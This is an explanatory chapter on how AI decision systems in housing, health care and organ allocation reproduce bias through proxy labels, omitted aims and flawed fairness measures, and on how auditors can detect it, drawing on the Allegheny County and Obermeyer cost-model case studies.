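# How AI decision systems reproduce bias, and how organisations can detect it

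## The parts of a decision system and where bias enters

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to hire, which benefit claims to investigate, which patients to treat first, how to mark essays and whom to lend to. The AI is built around a model, a program that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. A *decision system* is the model together with the rule and the people that turn its output into a decision about someone.

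A decision system can perform well when judged against an organisation's own records and still be wrong about people, because the records may reflect earlier unfairness, leave some people out, or measure something other than what the organisation cares about. To find these faults, an auditor first needs to know the parts of the system.

### How past records become a decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does not have enough supportive housing for the homeless people who need it. Its Department of Human Services ranks them with a model, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, and publishes much of how the model works.

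The model in a decision system is trained on past records. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), a web page that the county has since updated, lists 18,008 housing assessments from 2016 through 2024 as training data. Each record contains *features*, the facts about a person that the model uses as inputs. In a housing system, these might include age, earlier shelter stays and hospital visits. Some are *proxy features*, which reveal a protected characteristic such as race or disability, either alone or combined with other inputs. A home address is often a proxy feature.

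Each record also holds a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The county wants to know how badly a person will fare without housing, but no database contains this *intended outcome*. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) call such things unobservable constructs, which an organisation can only infer from observations and assumptions. The county infers harm from four events in the year after a person contacts its housing service: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and a shelter stay or enrolment with a street outreach team (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, 2026). Each is a *proxy outcome*, a label that stands in for an intended outcome that is hard to observe.

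A label's exact definition determines which cases it counts. A methodology report by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2026) defines the mental health label as at least one inpatient service paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Inpatient services that a private insurer paid for do not count. In the training data, 12.1% of people met the definition.

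*Training* searches for the way of combining features that best predicts the label. The best way is the one that makes the *objective function*, usually a measure of prediction error, as large or as small as possible. The county trains a separate model for each event, then combines the resulting probabilities into a *score* from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. The county weights each probability to set how much a jail booking counts relative to a psychiatric admission.

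A *threshold* turns the score into a decision. In the simplest version, everyone at or above a certain score is offered housing and everyone below it waits. In real systems, the decision also depends on eligibility rules, vacancies and staff judgement. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points to two further choices that tests of a model usually leave out. The first is who enters the pool, since a homeless person who never contacts the housing service never receives a score. The second is which actions are available, since places may be divided fairly and still not be the right help.

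### Two meanings of bias

People use "bias" to mean two things. It can mean a difference in results between groups, as when one group receives offers half as often as another. It can also mean a systematic error in measurement, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too low. *Label bias* is error in the labels that differs systematically between groups. Random label errors are a separate and milder problem. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models coped well with random label errors but were sensitive to even modest label bias.

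Either kind of bias can occur without the other. Suppose that in two groups of 100 applicants, 40 people in the first and 20 in the second would come to serious harm without housing. If the records capture every case and the model picks out exactly those people, the first group gets twice as many offers even though there are no errors in the records or the model's selections.

Suppose instead that the records list 30 people in each group who came to harm, and the model picks out those people, so both groups receive the same number of offers. But another 15 people in the second group came to harm and went to hospitals that do not share data with the county. An auditor who compared only the number of offers would flag the first case and pass the second.

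The first case can still be unfair. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, where the data do not match the world as it is, from societal bias, where the data accurately record objectionable conditions. They note that even a perfect count of crimes would reflect social conditions and how the law defines a crime. Ruling out measurement error therefore does not settle whether a difference between groups is just.

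### Four measures of a system's results

Auditors describe results with a few standard measures. The invented counts below are from a test on 200 past applicants who never received housing, so the county could see what happened to them without it. A score at or above the threshold is high and would have led to an offer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, harm recorded | 24 | 12 |
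| High score, no harm recorded | 16 | 8 |
| Low score, harm recorded | 12 | 16 |
| Low score, no harm recorded | 48 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives a given decision. Here it is 40% for group A and 20% for group B.

A *false positive* is a person for whom the model predicted the outcome but the records do not show it. Of the 64 people in group A without recorded harm, 16 had high scores, a false positive rate of 25%. In group B the rate was 8 out of 72, or 11%.

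A *false negative* is a person the model passed over but whose records show the outcome. The false negative rate is 12 out of 36 (33%) in group A and 16 out of 28 (57%) in group B.

A model is *calibrated* if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. In both groups, 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers came to recorded harm, so this model is calibrated. However, it misses a much larger share of the harm in group B. A system can therefore pass one measure of fairness and fail another.

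Whether a "positive" prediction helps or harms someone depends on the system. In the housing example, a positive prediction brings help, so a false negative denies someone a home. In lending, the positive outcome is often default, so a false positive denies someone a loan. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes this reversal as a frequent source of confusion. An auditor should write down what each error does to the person concerned before comparing any rates.

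### Five places where bias enters

The earliest sources of bias are past decisions and gaps in the data. Records reflect the judgements of the staff who made them and omit people the organisation never saw. They may also contain *selective labels*, which are outcomes recorded only for people who earlier received a certain decision. For example, the county cannot observe how a person it housed would have fared on the street.

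Bias can also enter through the choice of label, the outcome the system is trained to predict. A proxy label may track the intended outcome more closely for one group than for another, as when health costs are used to measure health needs.

The objective can distort results even when the label is sound. Training optimises only for what the objective function contains, so minimising the total number of errors does not penalise a system for making more of them about one group than another.

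When a decision system sorts people or outcomes into categories, it treats everything in a category as alike. Under a rule of "four or more emergency visits", a person with three visits counts the same as a person with none. A category called "Other" may combine people with little in common.

Finally, organisations prefer what is easy to count. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose labels. The data scientists used data they already had, and weighed validity against simplicity, predictability, portability and cost. When a candidate label proved hard to predict, some swapped it for another. This is often sensible engineering, but the system may then predict something different from what the organisation wanted to know.

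Bias that enters at different points needs different remedies, and calling it all "biased data" hides this. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses many women's smiles, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a hiring model, trained on human ratings of candidates, that seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve because the new records contain ratings with the same bias.

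### Why accuracy against a wrong label proves little

Developers usually test a model by setting some records aside before training, having the model predict their labels, and counting how often its predictions match. The test uses the same kind of label as the training, so if that label is wrong, a model that reproduces its errors scores well.

By the outcomes recorded in the table, the model is right about 72 people in group A and 76 in group B, so it appears slightly more accurate for group B. Suppose that the records for group A are complete, but that 12 of the 64 people in group B with low scores and no recorded harm had a psychiatric stay that Medicaid did not pay for and the table therefore does not show. The model is then right about only 64 people in group B. Its false negative rate there is 70%, and 35% of the group's low scorers came to harm, compared with 20% in group A. Group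 B also has the greater need, with 40 people harmed against 36 in group A, but it would have received half as many offers.

Good calibration does not protect against a flawed label. As *Classification* explains, ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups, provided that the features reveal who belongs to which group. However, the model is calibrated to the label, whether or not the label is accurate. Comparing the model with a second one may not help either. Jacobs and Wallach warn of a "false sense of security" when an auditor checks one measure against another that shares its flaw, as when two models of reoffending both use arrests as a proxy for crimes.

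Medical imaging offers direct evidence, because researchers can score the same model against experts' labels and against less reliable ones. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) tested a model that outlines the bones and discs of the neck on scans. On 76 scans, its outlines scored 0.897 against experts' outlines, where 1 is perfect overlap. The same outlines scored 0.973 against labels from another model, which had learned from some of the same expert examples and so made similar mistakes. The fairness results also changed. None of 63 tests found a statistically significant difference between groups when the expert labels were used, but 11 did with the machine-made labels. All 11 were for age, even though the measured age gap had become smaller. Scores within each age group now varied so little that even a trivial gap was statistically significant.

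A faulty label can also exaggerate a real gap. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) examines a model that outlines breast tumours and performs worse for younger patients. The gap between age groups looked 40% larger when measured against automated labels than against expert radiologists' labels. Training a model on the automated labels widened the true gap by 66%. In the invented housing example, the records understated the gap between the two groups' false negative rates, showing 24 percentage points when the true gap was 37. An auditor therefore cannot correct for a faulty label by assuming that it always errs in one direction. An organisation that ranks people for housing also rarely has expert labels to use instead.

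### The order of the checks

An audit should first establish what the system predicts and how that differs from the intended outcome, because most later tests measure the system against the label. It should then look for what the organisation left out because it was hard to count.

The auditor checks the training data only after that, looking for traces of past decisions and for missing people. An experiment supports checking the label before looking for missing people. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately damaged the training data of several models, then tested the models on undamaged data. One model predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year. Before the damage, it correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, with a gap of 8 percentage points. Removing 80% of the women from the training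 data left the gap at 9 points, while mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners raised it to 21. Label errors made no significant difference in a dataset on reoffending, and the effects of the damage were generally greater where other features revealed a person's group. The test data could also contain errors from before the experiment.

After checking the data, the auditor checks the categories and then the objective. Many organisations compare results between groups first, but this should come after these steps, when the auditor knows how far to trust the recorded outcomes and can look for other evidence where they are unreliable. The auditor checks the system in use last, because staff may override or misread the scores. Use can also create a *feedback loop*, in which the system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

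## Comparing what the system predicts with what it is meant to predict

In the first check of an audit, which requires no statistics, the auditor writes down the outcome the system is meant to predict and the label it actually predicts, then lists the ways the two could differ more for one group than for another.

### Writing down the intended outcome and the label

Finding out what a model predicts can take persistence. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use decision systems, describes an imagined audit of a health organisation that has a "risk engine". The team lead says that it predicts risk. The auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts each patient's total medical costs over the next year. Words such as "risk", "need" and "suitability" describe what a model is meant to predict, so the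 auditor should keep asking until someone names the column of data that it does predict and the period it covers.

The intended outcome depends on the decision the score supports, so the auditor asks staff what that decision is and what they would most like to know when making it. The team in the example offers extra help to patients whose health is likely to get worse, so the intended outcome is a need for care that extra help could meet.

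The *Playbook* calls the intended outcome the "ideal target" and the label the "actual target". It lists pairs that the researchers met while working with hospitals, insurers and public agencies, including these:

| Use | Intended outcome | What the system predicts or measures | How the two could differ by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra care | Health needs | Total cost of care | Black patients receive less spending for the same needs |
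| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance among equally urgent cases |
| Predicting missed appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more barriers to attending |
| Predicting new disease | Onset of the disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance bill | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |
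| Grading arthritis of the knee | Severity of the arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

These suspected differences still need to be tested, starting where outside evidence already points to a problem. Researchers have known for decades that the American health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so a model that uses cost to identify patients with high health needs should be among the first tested.

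### Testing a measure of something nobody can observe

Jacobs and Wallach take their methods for checking labels from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things such as intelligence and socioeconomic status. The methods involve stating and testing the assumptions behind each measure. A researcher who uses income to measure socioeconomic status, for example, assumes that wealth and education add nothing important, and would rank an artist with a large fortune and a small income too low.

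Errors that differ by group also occur in everyday measurements. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on the heights that people report on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by larger amounts.

A good measure needs *reliability*, meaning that it gives similar results when someone measures the same thing again. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 under a model that judged teachers by their pupils' test scores, and 96 the next year. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was probably measuring something else. A reliable measure can still be wrong, as when a bathroom scale always reads too low.

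The other requirement is *construct validity*, or how well a measure captures the idea it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into several kinds, and an auditor can turn each into a question. The right-hand column shows how these questions apply when health costs are used to measure health needs.

| Kind of validity | Question to ask | Cost as a measure of health needs |
|---|---|---|
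| Face | Do the results look plausible to people who know the field? | Yes, since sick people generate costs |
| Content | Does the measure cover what belongs to the intended outcome, and nothing else? | No, since costs also depend on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with well-tested measures of the same thing? | Broadly, since costs rise with illness |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something that it should not? | Yes, it picks up differences in access, which vary with race |
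| Predictive | Does it predict other things that should go with the intended outcome? | Not equally well for Black and White patients |
| Consequential | What happens to people when an organisation acts on it? | Black patients have to be sicker to receive the same help |

Jacobs and Wallach add hypothesis validity, which means that the measure supports what researchers already believe about the subject. Researchers in some traditions treat it as part of predictive validity.

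In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022) compare face validity to a statistical test that can reject a hypothesis but not confirm it. An implausible measure is a bad one, but looking plausible does not show that a measure is good. Cost looks like a plausible measure of need, which helps to explain why so many developers chose it.

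Predictive validity offers stronger evidence when the second outcome comes from a different source. Allegheny County's tool for screening reports of child abuse and neglect, which is separate from its housing model, uses removal from home as a proxy for harm and predicts whether the authorities will remove a child. As Coston and colleagues recount, researchers checked the tool's scores against hospital records and found that the scores also identified children with a heightened risk of an injury that needed hospital treatment. This agreement is informative because hospitals do not decide on removals. An auditor would still need to repeat the comparison for each group, because a proxy can track harm well on average but poorly for some families.

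Coston and colleagues regard validity as a precondition for judging fairness. Health care provides the clearest demonstration.

### A model that ranked patients by cost

American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex illnesses. Enrolled patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive and limited, so many organisations use a commercial model to choose patients. By industry estimates, developers and health systems apply models of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

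Outside researchers rarely have access to the inner workings of such a system. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the model's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later health records, all from one large academic hospital. Between 2013 and 2015, the study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of whom had insurance.

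The model used a year of insurance claims, with each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. If their scores were above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

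The researchers first compared costs for Black and White patients with the same score and found almost no difference. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. By the standard test of calibration, the model treated the two groups alike.

They then compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements matter because a count of conditions depends on which illnesses doctors diagnose and record.

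Comparing selection rates would have missed the problem, and might even have suggested that the system favoured Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. However, they were also much sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and their larger share of places was still too small to reflect this difference.

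To measure the shortfall, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the health gap, but it does not predict what a better model would achieve, because the swaps used illnesses recorded after the model had made its predictions and never moved a sicker White patient up from below the threshold.

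The findings come from a single hospital, but the researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, the Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the White patients.

### Why accurate predictions of cost were biased on health

Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Part of that gap reflects different illnesses, but $1,144 remained when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions.

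Suppose, as a simplified example, that each chronic condition leads to $10,000 of care for a White patient and $8,000 for a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will then both cost $40,000, so a model that predicts costs perfectly gives them the same score. The Black patient had to be sicker to get the same rank, which an auditor will find by checking the scores against illness but not by checking them against costs.

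More records of the same kind would not close the gap, as with the hiring model trained on biased ratings. Leaving race out of the features did not prevent the bias in the real model either, because the model could still predict the lower spending from past costs, diagnoses and procedures.

The lower spending has several possible causes. Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack transport, or be unable to leave work or children to see a doctor. Race may also affect care directly. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. They also point to lower trust in the health system and to doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients' pain. An auditor can establish that cost is a poor label for need without settling which cause matters most, though the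 causes matter to anyone trying to improve the care itself.

### Replacing the label

If the label causes the bias, changing the label should reduce it. To check this, the researchers trained three models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same method, excluded race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

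The table shows what the top 3% of patients accounted for under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the spending (12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%) but more of the illness (14.8% of active conditions instead of 10.5%). All three labels look defensible when judged by overall prediction, so a developer could pick one without noticing how it affected the composition of the group.

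The higher share of Black patients supports the new label here because the earlier comparison showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. A higher share alone would not prove that the label was better. Because the number of places is fixed, changing the label also takes places away from some patients, in this case those with high costs and fewer flare-ups.

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a fix on the national dataset. They kept the same sample, features and training process, but replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap. However, the test slightly favoured the new index because it measured success by health, which the index was built to reflect. Laboratory results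 would have been a more independent test.

### How much the doctors corrected

When people raise concerns about a model, organisations often reply that a person makes the final decision. At this hospital, doctors who were prompted to consider enrolling a patient also saw information from the patient's records and insurance claims, so they could notice that some patients were sicker than their scores indicated.

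They made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the same number of places at random from patients with the same scores. This difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

A second simulation also kept the original scores, but among patients with similar scores it chose those with the worst predicted health. Of the patients chosen, 26.9% were Black. The patients' records therefore contained enough information to correct much more of the bias. Selecting on predicted health alone raised the share to 29.2%.

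Enrolment depended on doctors' decisions and on other factors, such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. The simulations could not reproduce all of these factors. The comparison therefore shows that the human review process as a whole left most of the bias in place, but not how much the doctors contributed to that result.

### Running the check in another organisation

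The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* turns the study into a procedure for any organisation that has scores and later outcomes:

1. Choose a measure that is closer to the intended outcome than the label is. For health needs, this could be the number of chronic conditions that flare up in the following year.
2. Sort people by score and divide them into equal bins, such as tenths or hundredths.
3. In each bin, calculate every group's average on the chosen measure. Plot the averages against the scores, with margins of error.
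4. Look at the threshold where the decision changes. If the plot is unclear there, run a statistical test on the difference between groups.
5. Repeat the plot with the label in place of the chosen measure.

The two plots together help show whether the fault lies in the prediction or the label. If groups with equal scores differ on the label, the model predicts it badly for one group, possibly because the training data are unrepresentative. The *Playbook* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. They are designed to measure the right quantity but perform poorly for Black patients. If groups with equal scores match on the label but differ on the better measure, as they did in the care-management study, the label is at fault.

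The better measure also needs checking. A patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded chronic conditions or blood test results, so both measures may understate illness in groups with poor access to care. The *Playbook* recommends using as many different measures as possible. Agreement among them is most convincing when they do not all depend on the same doctor's visit.

The right comparison also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In an emergency department, a quick first assessment takes few resources and a missed heart attack may be fatal, so false negatives matter most. For one hospital, the *Playbook* team asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would never want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the hospital's records. By this measure, the existing triage index caught critical conditions much better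 in White patients than in Black patients. Few organisations have a ready-made measure of their intended outcome, and a panel of experienced staff is a practical way to build one.

When the check reveals label bias, the first repair to try is to retrain the model on the better measure and redraw the plots. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares candidate labels in advance, using a statistic based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the statistic differed clearly between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but not significantly when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed significantly under every label, so a label that works near one threshold may not work near another.

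Sometimes the records contain no better label, and the organisation has to collect one. A partner of the *Playbook* team wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. A model trained on all patients would have treated anyone without a blood sugar test as healthy. The partner instead trained the model only on patients who had taken the test, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest scores. Early results showed that these patients were disproportionately people of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. The kits are needed to check the model's predictions, because patients who have had a test may differ from those who have not.

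Organisations that buy a model may be unable to retrain it. They can still make the plots using their own patients' data, press the vendor for a different label, or look for another product. If nothing reduces the bias enough, the *Playbook* advises suspending the model.

### The case for predicting cost

Cost was a reasonable first choice of label. Care-management programmes aim partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs seem to offer the most savings. Insurers also record costs consistently for everyone, whereas health has no single measure. The wider industry also favoured what was easy to measure. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used models, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

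UnitedHealth Group, which made the model and sold it as Impact Pro, used this argument in its public response. It said the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). That was true, and it would be a good defence if the scores were used to set a budget. But hospitals were using them to decide who needed help, and accuracy about cost is no defence against the complaint that they chose the wrong people.

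Even a hospital that cared only about preventable spending would have had little reason to train its model on total costs. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while spending more on primary care and help at home. The relevant costs are therefore the avoidable ones. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2% of these, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total costs, and a model trained on avoidable costs did better than both.

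A competitor's study provides better evidence for using cost as the label. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, tested two of their own firm's models on people in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. Both models predict cost without using a patient's past costs as a feature. The main test compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. Among patients in the top 3% of one model's scores, White patients averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients 21.5. The other model showed no meaningful gap either.

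Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past costs, and making little use of records of procedures, prevented the bias. But a cost label may have had little bias to reproduce in this sample. Black patients had about as many recorded conditions as White patients and slightly higher costs, at $978 a month against $915, so the overall averages did not show the lower spending that caused the bias in the hospital study. The count of conditions also came from insurance claims. A person who seldom sees a doctor has low costs and few recorded conditions, so comparing the two cannot reveal undiagnosed illness. Rode and Leida acknowledge that undiagnosed conditions could be a further source of bias.

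The test still shows why an auditor should measure the gap between a label and what it is meant to represent before calling the label biased. Whether cost misrepresents need depends on the population, the insurance scheme and the records, so a result from one hospital may not hold at another.

### Need and benefit

Predicting illness instead of cost still assumes that the sickest patients will benefit most from a care-management programme. The programme should go to the people it will help most, and they are not always the sickest. Someone with a terminal illness may gain little from extra appointments, while someone with moderate but uncontrolled diabetes may avoid losing a foot. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems make this assumption because it turns a hard problem into an ordinary prediction.

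A programme's benefit to a person is the difference between what happens to them with it and what would happen without it, and nobody can observe both. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this difference as much harder to estimate than a person's risk without help, and impossible to evaluate using existing records. If benefit does not rise steadily with risk, selecting people by risk alone wastes some of the programme's places.

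*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compared choosing people by risk with choosing them by estimated benefit. Choosing by risk generally did more good than choosing at random, which supports the common practice. Choosing by estimated benefit could do considerably better, even for policymakers with a moderate preference for helping those at highest risk. But that result relied on simulated estimates of benefit, which may have been more accurate than real datasets allow, since the datasets often contained too little information to show who would gain.

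Many people also believe, on moral grounds, that the worst off have the strongest claim to help, even when someone else would gain slightly more. An organisation that takes this view can defend a label based on need without proving that need predicts benefit. If an organisation instead justifies its system by results, the auditor should ask for evidence, ideally from a trial, that the programme helps people with high scores more than people with lower ones.

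### What the industry has changed

New York's financial and health regulators responded to the study in October 2019 by telling UnitedHealth Group to show that its model was not discriminatory or stop using it. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries all declined to comment. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, an insurer, has since said the study taught it that people who use less care do not necessarily need less.

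It is much less clear whether the products changed. In written testimony to the United States Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased models remained in use. At the hearing, he described working unpaid with the manufacturer's technical team to rebuild the model (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*). He did not know whether the company was selling the rebuilt version or the original. None of the companies with similar models had publicly disavowed them.

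This testimony is limited evidence that vendors still use cost, because they rarely publish what their models predict and may have changed them without announcing it. However, *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that organisations often use cost data to allocate resources or find high-risk patients, and warns that models that ignore racial disparities in those data may perpetuate them.

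Obermeyer asked the Senate for a rule that would make the first check easier. It would stop developers from marketing a model that predicts health costs as one that predicts "health risks" or "health needs", which many vendors were doing at the time. A buyer can impose the same rule without legislation by requiring the contract to name the label.

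## Finding what was left out because it was hard to count

After naming the label, the auditor looks for aims that the system does not measure. A housing department may want people to feel safe, and a hospital may want patients to be in less pain, but these aims can't affect a score if nobody records whether people feel safe or how much pain they are in.

### Why countable things crowd out the rest

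Organisations already hold records from billing, tax and administration, and reusing them is almost free. Asking thousands of patients about their pain takes staff time, and gathering enough answers to train a model may take years. Health costs became a common label for illness partly because insurers already had them on file.

A model can optimise only quantities that someone has recorded for each case as variables. It gives no weight to an aim that has no variable, however much the organisation cares about it. The model may still advance that aim by chance, if the aim rises and falls with something that staff do record.

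People favour numbers even when they decide without a model. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, report 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their plans in advance. In most of them, participants chose between two options, each better in one respect, and the researchers varied which respect was shown as a number. Twenty experiments found *quantification fixation*, a shift towards the option that was better in the respect shown as a number, and the other tested a possible explanation.

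In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined being managers choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer had a 95% chance of advancing and a 70% chance of staying with the company. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Some participants saw words in place of some or all of the figures, but a key explained, for example, that "almost certain" meant 95%, so everyone had the same information.

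| What participants saw as numbers | Share who chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Chance of advancing only | 44.2% |
| Chance of staying only | 21.8% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |

Changing which chance appeared as a number doubled the engineer's support. The results did not differ significantly between showing both chances as numbers and showing both in words, so the distortion came from mixing the two formats.

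The effect can cost people money. In another experiment, participants hired a worker and earned a bonus that depended on the worker's score in a trivia quiz. They saw each candidate's results in a maths game and an angle-judging game, one as a number and the other as a bar. The maths result was the better predictor of the quiz score. Participants who saw the angles result as a number earned 6% less than those who saw the maths result as a number.

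Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the ease of comparing numbers. To test this, they asked people to choose between two park plans, one with more benefit to the community and the other more efficient. With scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the plan with more benefit when the benefit scores were shown as numbers, compared with 75.0% when the efficiency scores were. The researchers then wrote the same values as fractions that are harder to compare, such as 51/68 and 23/92. The shares became 72.7% and 78.4%, so showing a score as a number no longer gave it an advantage. People who felt less comfortable with numbers were also less susceptible to the effect, but mathematical skill made no clear difference.

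Most participants were making quick choices online, and the experiments did not involve building a decision system, so they are indirect evidence about how data scientists choose variables. The participants were in a position closer to that of a caseworker who has both a score and a page of notes. The effect may also reverse where numbers seem distasteful, as in a choice between romantic partners.

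### Listing every aim

To find what is missing, an auditor should list the relevant factors before looking at the database, because a list drawn from the database will include only what was recorded.

1. Write down every aim of the decision. Take the aims from the law or policy behind it, the staff who make it and the people it affects.
2. Beside each aim, write the variable that represents it, the period the variable covers, and the record or instrument it comes from. Where there is no variable, write "none".
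3. For each gap, ask who would rank higher if the missing part counted. These people lose when it counts for nothing.

The list should include the period and the instrument because an organisation can have a variable for an aim and still miss part of that aim. The data may stop too early, cover the wrong period or come from a device that works badly for some people.

Leaving out information that is hard to count biases a system against a group when the resulting losses fall mainly on that group, even if every recorded figure is correct. If the losses fall evenly across groups, decisions get worse without favouring anyone. An auditor can often test for this bias on a small scale. Staff might interview 200 applicants about an unrecorded need, then check whether it differs by group among people with equal scores.

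### A transplant score that stopped at five years

The United Kingdom has too few donor livers for the people who need one. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, officials considered three goals when they designed the current allocation system. Livers could go to the sickest patients, to those likely to live longest after a transplant, or to those whose lives a transplant would extend the most, so the choice of goal would change who received one.

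Officials chose to allocate livers by the extra life patients would gain from a transplant. Before 2018, transplant centres received livers from their own geographic zones and offered them to patients according to estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Since then, the National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adult patients across the country by a Transplant Benefit Score. The scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of the total.

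NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as a subtraction:

benefit = estimated five-year survival with this donor's liver − estimated five-year survival on the waiting list

The estimates use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The patient with the highest score for a particular liver receives the offer. Applied to this score, the list of aims might look like this:

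| Aim | What the score contains | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing deaths on the waiting list | Estimated survival without a transplant, up to five years | People whose risk the estimates understate |
| Adding years of life | Estimated survival with a transplant, up to five years | People likely to live well beyond five years, many of them young |
| Relieving symptoms | None | People with severe symptoms but a lower risk of death |
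| Limiting long waits | None, for most patients | People who have already waited a long time |

An omission can be deliberate. The British Liver Trust explains that the score leaves out waiting time for most patients because research showed it served none of the three goals.

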